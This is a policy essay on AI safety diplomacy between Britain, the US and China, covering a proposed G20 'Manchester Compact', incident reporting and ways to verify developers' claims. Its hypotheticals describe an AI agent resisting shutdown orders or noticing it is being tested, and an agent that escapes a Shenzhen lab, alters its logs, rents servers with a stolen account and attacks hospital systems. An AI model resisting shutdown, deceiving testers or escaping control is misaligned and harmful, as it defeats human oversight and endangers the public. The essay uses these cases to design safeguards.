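The Trump administration has been asking its allies to guard their technology while also building a dialogue with China on AI risk. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold new talks. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, China's vice-premier, led the first in New York in September. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion.

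Days later, Xi visited Washington, and the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Bessent suggested that future meetings could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to groups outside government. In a speech on 10 November, he also said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

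The dialogue is more closely tied to economic competition than that agenda suggests. China's commerce ministry treats it as part of the two countries' trade consultations, alongside tariffs and investment, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The US Treasury leads the dialogue, and the Commerce Department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council also directed the writing of the November chip rule, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

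The chip rule was therefore a good test of linkage. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. But two days later Xi met Trump in Shenzhen and called for the countries to work together against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, as reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting did not mention AI chips.

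After the meeting, Bessent announced the understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions. The Chinese foreign ministry's account was more cautious, as Centrum.cz points out. It supported human control of AI in general but mentioned no specific limits on military systems. According to TechRadar, neither government has explained how it would check that the other is complying.

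The two governments also set 27 November for the next round of their AI dialogue, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. China was willing to plan safety talks despite a new restriction aimed directly at its companies. This is the best recent evidence that technology controls need not end such talks, but it covers only a few days, and Beijing may have wanted to protect a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027.

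Diplomacy can weaken restrictions even when negotiators refuse to discuss them. Trump has put off tougher chip limits, according to American media reports that HeadTopics cites. When reporters asked about divisions in his administration over how hard to press Beijing, he said he did not think it wise to "insult China just before you get there". He probably wanted a successful summit, and the AI dialogue was only part of that.

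### Cover for Britain, or competition

If Bessent can exchange testing practices with Beijing, American officials can't easily object in principle when Britain's AISI does something similar. Former American diplomats have also defended talks on national security grounds. Jeannette Chu, who worked on export controls at the US embassy in Beijing, said that talking helps Washington see where Chinese AI is going and what has failed (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

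Chu's argument also applies to Britain, but it could discourage Beijing from cooperating. She presented knowledge of Chinese vulnerabilities as something the United States might exploit. A Chinese laboratory that reads this may decide not to tell foreign testers about its failures, and a safety exchange needs that information.

The American example is also a precedent for only some of what Britain might do. American officials can decide which of their own methods to share with China, but they may not trust British officials to decide whether to share methods learned from American companies. Trump is willing to talk to Xi, but at the Shenzhen summit he said the United States opposed international regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Burnham can't assume that Washington would react to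 a British text for the G20 in the same way as to a private British conversation with China.

The US-China dialogue has already made Britain less useful as a go-between. If American and Chinese experts begin comparing tests, AISI will also be less distinctive. Gina Neff, who runs a technology centre at the University of Cambridge, still thinks Britain could help bring the Americans in by acting as a bridge to China, according to mitk.am. That seems most plausible for technical work that neither government wants to receive directly from its rival.

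The American channel cannot yet fully replace a British one. It is unclear from public statements who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Earlier lines between Washington and Beijing have not always worked. After American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, according to The Straits Times.

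Even if the new channel works, a warning about an agent attacking a British bank would have to pass from Beijing to Washington before it reached London. The Americans would probably pass it on, but they might first check whether the same agent was attacking them. A direct British line to Beijing could save several hours, and because it would leak so little, Washington has less reason to oppose it than any other part of Britain's engagement with China.

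A British channel would be most valuable if Washington and Beijing stopped speaking. The trade truce could collapse, for example, or an arms sale to Taiwan could lead China to suspend the AI dialogue as it suspended the nuclear consultations. Britain would then be one of the few American allies with both a respected testing institute and some contact with Chinese officials. But British talks with China, which looked harmless while Bessent was holding his own, would then look disloyal.

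Ministers could prepare for this while the American dialogue is still running. They could ask Washington to agree that incident warnings between Britain and China would continue during a breakdown. They could also show American developers that the channel carries none of their secrets. Washington might refuse, but Britain would learn that before a crisis, while it could still decide how much of AISI's access to risk.

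## The proposed G20 agreement as a test

The Manchester Compact would ask China to help make frontier AI safer while Britain kept its restrictions on Chinese buyers and researchers. In early December 2026 it consists of little more than four principles and a date, but it will be a harder test than any meeting so far of whether Britain can keep the two policies separate.

### What Burnham has proposed

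In *PM speech at UNGA*, Burnham (2026) announced the plan at the United Nations on 22 September. He wanted a single set of global principles and standards for AI, modelled on the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed principles "which everyone implemented at home in a way that was right for them".

That model included more checking than Burnham mentioned. After the crisis, G20 leaders endorsed new rules on how much capital banks must hold, and assessors from the Basel Committee, which wrote the rules, compared each country's law with them. They judged China compliant in 2013. A year later they found the European Union "materially non-compliant", but had no power to punish it. China has accepted foreign scrutiny of its regulations before. But the assessors were mostly reading legal texts, and everyone already agreed how to measure a bank's capital, whereas nobody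 has an equivalent measure of whether people control an AI system.

By 30 November, when Burnham gave evidence to a committee of senior MPs, he had four principles. In the version in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wants governments to agree that:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents;
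- independent experts can check whether developers are managing those risks;
- AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept from bad actors.

Burnham went a little further in person, saying the independent experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript that the Labour MP Liam Byrne published (Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He also called the principles the start of a conversation. That was fair, because a Politico article relayed by the Greek news site Enikos said he and his team had still been working on them that weekend. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who chairs the parliamentary group on AI, said the principles needed a great deal more work.

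### The letter from AISI

Burnham supported his case with a letter from AISI's directors, dated 29 November. They wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They said it was "highly uncertain" how far this would go, and gave the same caveat when they concluded that AI might outpace human oversight.

Burnham read out both caveats, but his own language was firmer. He spoke of a tipping point and a line in the sand, while the passages he quoted described what could happen, without a probability.

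One of Politico's sources said that, after the cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, Burnham had asked AISI for a letter setting out its strongest concerns, to coincide with the hearing. The directors may well have written the same thing without being asked. But Chinese officials who want to dismiss the letter can say it was written for political purposes, and AISI would probably persuade them better with the test results behind the letter.

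### Human control

China would find the first principle the easiest to sign. Xi Jinping already says that AI should remain under human control, and Chinese regulators are drafting a mandatory standard for agents. Burnham's wording also leaves open which humans should be in control, so it would suit a one-party state as well as a democracy.

But nobody knows how to keep the promise. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes AISI's directors as writing that there are "no known methods for ensuring" that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. A useful agreement would have to require something developers can do.

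Suppose governments agreed that a developer must order each new agent to shut down 1,000 times before release, and hold it back if it resists even once. Britain and China would need to exchange only the design of the test and the number of failures, which would leak very little capability. However, an agent that passes all 1,000 trials could still resist up to about 3 times in 1,000, at 95% confidence. If users gave it a million shutdown orders a day, it might ignore as many as 3,000 of them. The test would prove even less if the agent could tell it was being tested.

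A stricter rule would slow the process that worries AISI's directors. On 30 November Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged the US Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train future ones, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. If American companies alone waited, Chinese developers could catch up by as much as three months, when AISI put the gap in hacking at four to seven months. They would probably gain less, since American researchers would keep working in other ways. China could promise an equal wait, but Britain couldn't tell from outside which model a Chinese developer had used to train its next one.

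### What London would learn about an incident

The second principle would require Chinese developers to report incidents quickly. Chinese rules already require some reporting to domestic regulators, so the new step would be for Beijing to pass the information on.

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent escapes during testing at a laboratory in Shenzhen, rents servers abroad with a stolen account and starts trying passwords on hospital booking systems, including British ones. The times in the table are invented.

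| Hours after detection | What happens | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An engineer notices strange traffic and ends the test | The agent has altered its logs, or nobody is watching |
| 2 | The company works out which outside systems the agent reached | Managers decide that the incident is too small to count |
| 6 | The company tells its regulator | Managers fear a fine or a delayed launch |
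| 12 | The regulator tells the security and foreign ministries | Security officials classify the case |
| 18 | Beijing warns London | Neither side has a named contact on duty |
| 19 | British officials tell hospitals what to look for | The agent has moved to new servers |

The warning should give the time of the escape, the kinds of system under attack, the internet addresses the agent is using, whether it is still running and whom to call. Hospitals could block those addresses within minutes. Details of the flaw that lets the agent in are riskier to share. The two sides could agree to tell the software's maker first and to tell each other once a repair is ready, unless people are in immediate danger.

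The British government would probably not learn how the company had trained the agent or exactly how it escaped. A second report a month later could give the cause in general terms, for example that an engineer had left a network connection open. This would let AISI check its own test environments for the same mistake.

Most failures to warn London would probably happen before Beijing had anything to pass on. Suppose laboratories notice 70% of serious escapes and report 60% of those, Beijing passes on half of the reports, and 80% of its warnings arrive in time. London would then get a useful warning of about 17% of escapes. If the Compact led Beijing to pass on every report, the figure would rise only to about 34%. To raise it further, China would have to make its companies watch their agents more closely and protect engineers who report problems.

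Governments adopted a similar convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. The Soviet government had taken two days to admit the disaster, and did so only after a Swedish power station detected the fallout. Fallout can reveal an accident that a government is hiding, but an escaped AI agent may leave no trace abroad until it attacks something, and even then the victim may not know where it came from. Britain could therefore discover some incidents that China had hidden, but mostly those that had already done damage.

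Britain's own rules are incomplete. The Prime Minister's Office says a cyber security bill will require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but that duty falls on the victims of attacks rather than AI companies. The government has put international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Burnham may therefore end up asking Xi to enforce a duty on Moonshot that Britain has not yet imposed on Google DeepMind.

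### Ways to check what developers claim

The third principle is the most intrusive. Governments could rely on company statements, outside evaluators, inspections or the monitoring of computing power, and each would reveal something different.

A company statement reveals only what the company chooses to disclose. It takes little effort to produce, and critics can compare it with later events. But Britain would have to trust the company to tell the truth and the Chinese government to punish a false statement.

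Outside tests of Chinese open-weight models already work without trust, as AISI's have shown, but they come too late to prevent a release.

Testing a model before release requires the developer's consent, and Britain can't count on getting it even from American companies. In September, The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US* cited reports that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had also redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Chinese companies will notice if Britain demands more access from them than Anthropic gives.

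Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, could see whether it had skipped a test or ignored a bad result. Amodei wants American law to require them. But they would also learn how the company trains its models, so China is unlikely to let a British evaluator work at DeepSeek, and the American government would object to a Chinese evaluator at OpenAI. Chinese evaluators could do the job in China, but Britain would then have to trust them. Evaluators from a country such as Singapore might be acceptable to both sides, though they would also go home knowing how the companies train their models.

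Inspections by foreign officials have worked for weapons. From 1988 American inspectors stood outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, without needing to see how the missiles worked. An AI inspector would have a harder job, because a finished model fits on a few hard drives and can be sent over a network. Inspectors would have to examine training records and code, which reveal far more than the vehicle checks did. China would also expect equal treatment, so Britain would have to admit Chinese inspectors to Google DeepMind's offices in London. No international AI inspectorate exists, and this British government seems very unlikely to invite one on those terms.

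Monitoring computing power reveals less about the models. A chip such as Nvidia's H200 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, so a 100-megawatt data centre could run about 70,000 of them. Satellites can spot a building of that size and its cooling equipment without the owner's help, but they can't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A hidden cluster of 5,000 chips would need only about 7 megawatts and could look like an ordinary data centre.

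Researchers hope to build tamper-resistant devices that would confirm what chips were used for without exposing the model. Governments can't yet rely on such devices.

Monitoring also ties Britain's cooperation with China on safety to its competition on technology more closely than any other option does. An accurate count of a Chinese company's chips would show whether it was respecting an agreed limit on training, and also whether it had obtained chips in breach of American export law. Amodei gave Beijing a reason for suspicion by supporting a bill for closer tracking of exported Nvidia chips in the same essay that called for embedded evaluators. Monitors could report only the total number of chips and leave out chip models and serial numbers, but a Chinese company with smuggled chips would still have good reason to refuse monitoring, and Britain couldn't promise that Washington would ignore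 what the monitors found.

| Option | What it reveals | Does it work without trust? | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company statements | Whatever the company discloses | No | Yes |
| Outside tests of open-weight models | Abilities and safeguards after release | Yes | Yes |
| Outside tests before release | The same, plus an unreleased product | Only partly, because the company chooses what to hand over | Yes, with consent |
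| Embedded evaluators | Training methods and internal decisions | Only if both sides accept the evaluators | Not between Britain and China |
| Inspections | Records, code and site security | Largely, if inspectors have free access | No |
| Satellite monitoring of computing | The size of large data centres | Yes, but it misses small sites and can't show use | Yes |
| Chip-based monitoring | How much computing a developer used, and perhaps for what | That is the aim | No, only as research |

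### The trouble with "bad actors"

The fourth principle may be harder for China to accept than it sounds. Burnham told MPs that developers should concentrate their models "in the hands of good actors", which a company cannot do if it publishes a model's parameters. If China took him literally, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot would have to stop releasing their best models openly. Beijing regards such releases as a service to poorer countries, and governments that use the free models might well side with China.

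The phrase "bad actors" also resembles the "hostile actors" in the supply-chain declaration that Britain signed in November. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask whether "bad actors" includes the Chinese state. If it does, Britain is asking Beijing to endorse the restrictions on China.

Negotiators could avoid this by defining bad actors as criminals and terrorists, and by agreeing that no developer would publish the parameters of a model above a set level of hacking or biological ability. Governments would need to share test scores but not the dangerous answers behind them. Compliance would be unusually easy to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published a model, and AISI could test it that day. China has less reason to accept this rule than a vague promise of human control, since much of the burden would fall on its companies.

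### Obstacles before Manchester

In September 2026 all G20 members, including China, endorsed the Carolina Principles, a non-binding text on AI. This shows that Washington and Beijing can endorse the same document, but it weakens the case for another general agreement, because a government that wants to do no more can say that the G20 has already dealt with the subject. The Compact would be worth a year of diplomacy only if it added something specific, such as a reporting deadline or a release test.

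Donald Trump is a larger obstacle. He wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", the Associated Press reported. He has also called warnings of existential danger from AI a "HOAX", though Burnham points out that Trump accepts some of the risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). Burnham used Trump's word "guardrails" when he spoke to MPs, perhaps to make the idea easier for Washington to accept.

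Congress may be more helpful than the president. The Democrats' victories in the November midterm elections have made American safety legislation more likely, according to The Business Times. An American law on outside evaluators would bind the developers that Britain most wants to test, which the Compact alone could not do.

Britain has also weakened its position by staying out of the call that Norway and Finland led at the United Nations in September for human control of frontier models. Burnham nonetheless welcomed Norway's initiative in his speech that week and promised that Britain's plan would bring such efforts together. Governments that signed the call may wonder why they should follow a country that wouldn't join them.

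The timetable is tight too. Burnham told MPs that waiting until November 2027 for safeguards would be too late. Yet Politico expected no separate session on AI when G20 leaders meet in Miami in December 2026, because the war in Ukraine would dominate. British officials planned to raise the four principles there in private. Jonathan Black, a former British negotiator at the G20, expected something very general in Miami, such as a speech, and detailed talks only in 2027. The negotiators' meetings up to March usually settle what leaders will try to agree.

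Russia could also block the agreement, whether or not Vladimir Putin attends the summit, because it remains a member of the G20, which works by consensus. Trump invited Putin to Miami, but Burnham has said that British sanctions will keep him out of Manchester (Hornung 2026, *Burnham*).

In the same interview, Burnham admitted that an agreement between Washington and Beijing on supervising AI "feels challenging", but he thought Britain had to aim for one. An unnamed Labour MP told Politico that neither government had any idea what Britain wanted from the G20.

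### Three possible designs

Britain could seek one text from all G20 members, begin with like-minded countries, or start with technical standards and leave the politics until later.

The first design has the widest reach. The G20 includes both leading AI powers, and its members are 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union (Cabinet Office, *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*, 2026). But each member could remove whatever it disliked, probably starting with inspections. This design also exposes Britain to the most linkage. If Burnham needs Xi's signature by 28 November 2027, Beijing can ask for something in return, and its demands will grow as the date approaches.

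A senior figure familiar with the British discussions told Politico that Britain needed something almost like a "coalition of the willing". That name is also used for the group of countries supporting Ukraine, which has spent nearly two years on security plans that it hasn't yet put into effect. In April Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, had already named France, Germany and Canada as partners in AI security, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). AISI also has an agreement with its Australian counterpart, according to the British technology department (DSIT). These countries could share sensitive results and agree on a strict text fairly quickly.

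The middle powers have few frontier developers, however. Suppose, using invented figures, that companies under their control account for 10% of catastrophic AI risk and strict rules halve it. Total risk would fall by 5%, so a weak agreement that reduced risk by 6% everywhere would do more good. If the United States joined and the group covered 60% of the risk, the same strict rules would reduce the total by 30%. The value of a coalition therefore depends far more on whether the United States joins than on how many middle powers do. China would also call the coalition an exclusive group, and might be less willing to adopt its rules later.

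Some British officials prefer to start with standards that AI companies could largely enforce themselves, and attempt a formal agreement later. AISI is due to publish its proposals before Miami. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reported in October that it had already issued technical guidance on gaps in how developers test frontier models during training. Chinese engineers could help write a shutdown test or an incident form without their government conceding anything about export controls. But companies would be assessing their own compliance. Andrew Strait, who led AISI's work on societal resilience until August, also warned that fully developed standards would take years.

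| Design | Main advantage | What Britain gives up |
|---|---|---|
| All G20 members | China and the United States both sign | Strict rules, and some bargaining power as the summit approaches |
| Like-minded countries first | A stricter text and safer sharing of secrets | Chinese participation at the start, and probably American participation too |
| Technical standards first | Chinese experts can join with little risk of a leak | Political commitment, enforcement and probably speed |

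Britain can most easily keep safety cooperation separate from technological competition by starting with standards, provided it chooses ones it can finish. A form for reporting incidents and a list of emergency contacts would take weeks, and negotiators could have both ready for their March meeting. A test for deception or a limit on computing power would take much longer. Britain could discuss the form with China and every other G20 member while it worked on confidential tests with Canada and Australia. If China refused even the form, or demanded a looser investment rule in exchange for it, Burnham would find out eight months before the leaders met in Manchester.
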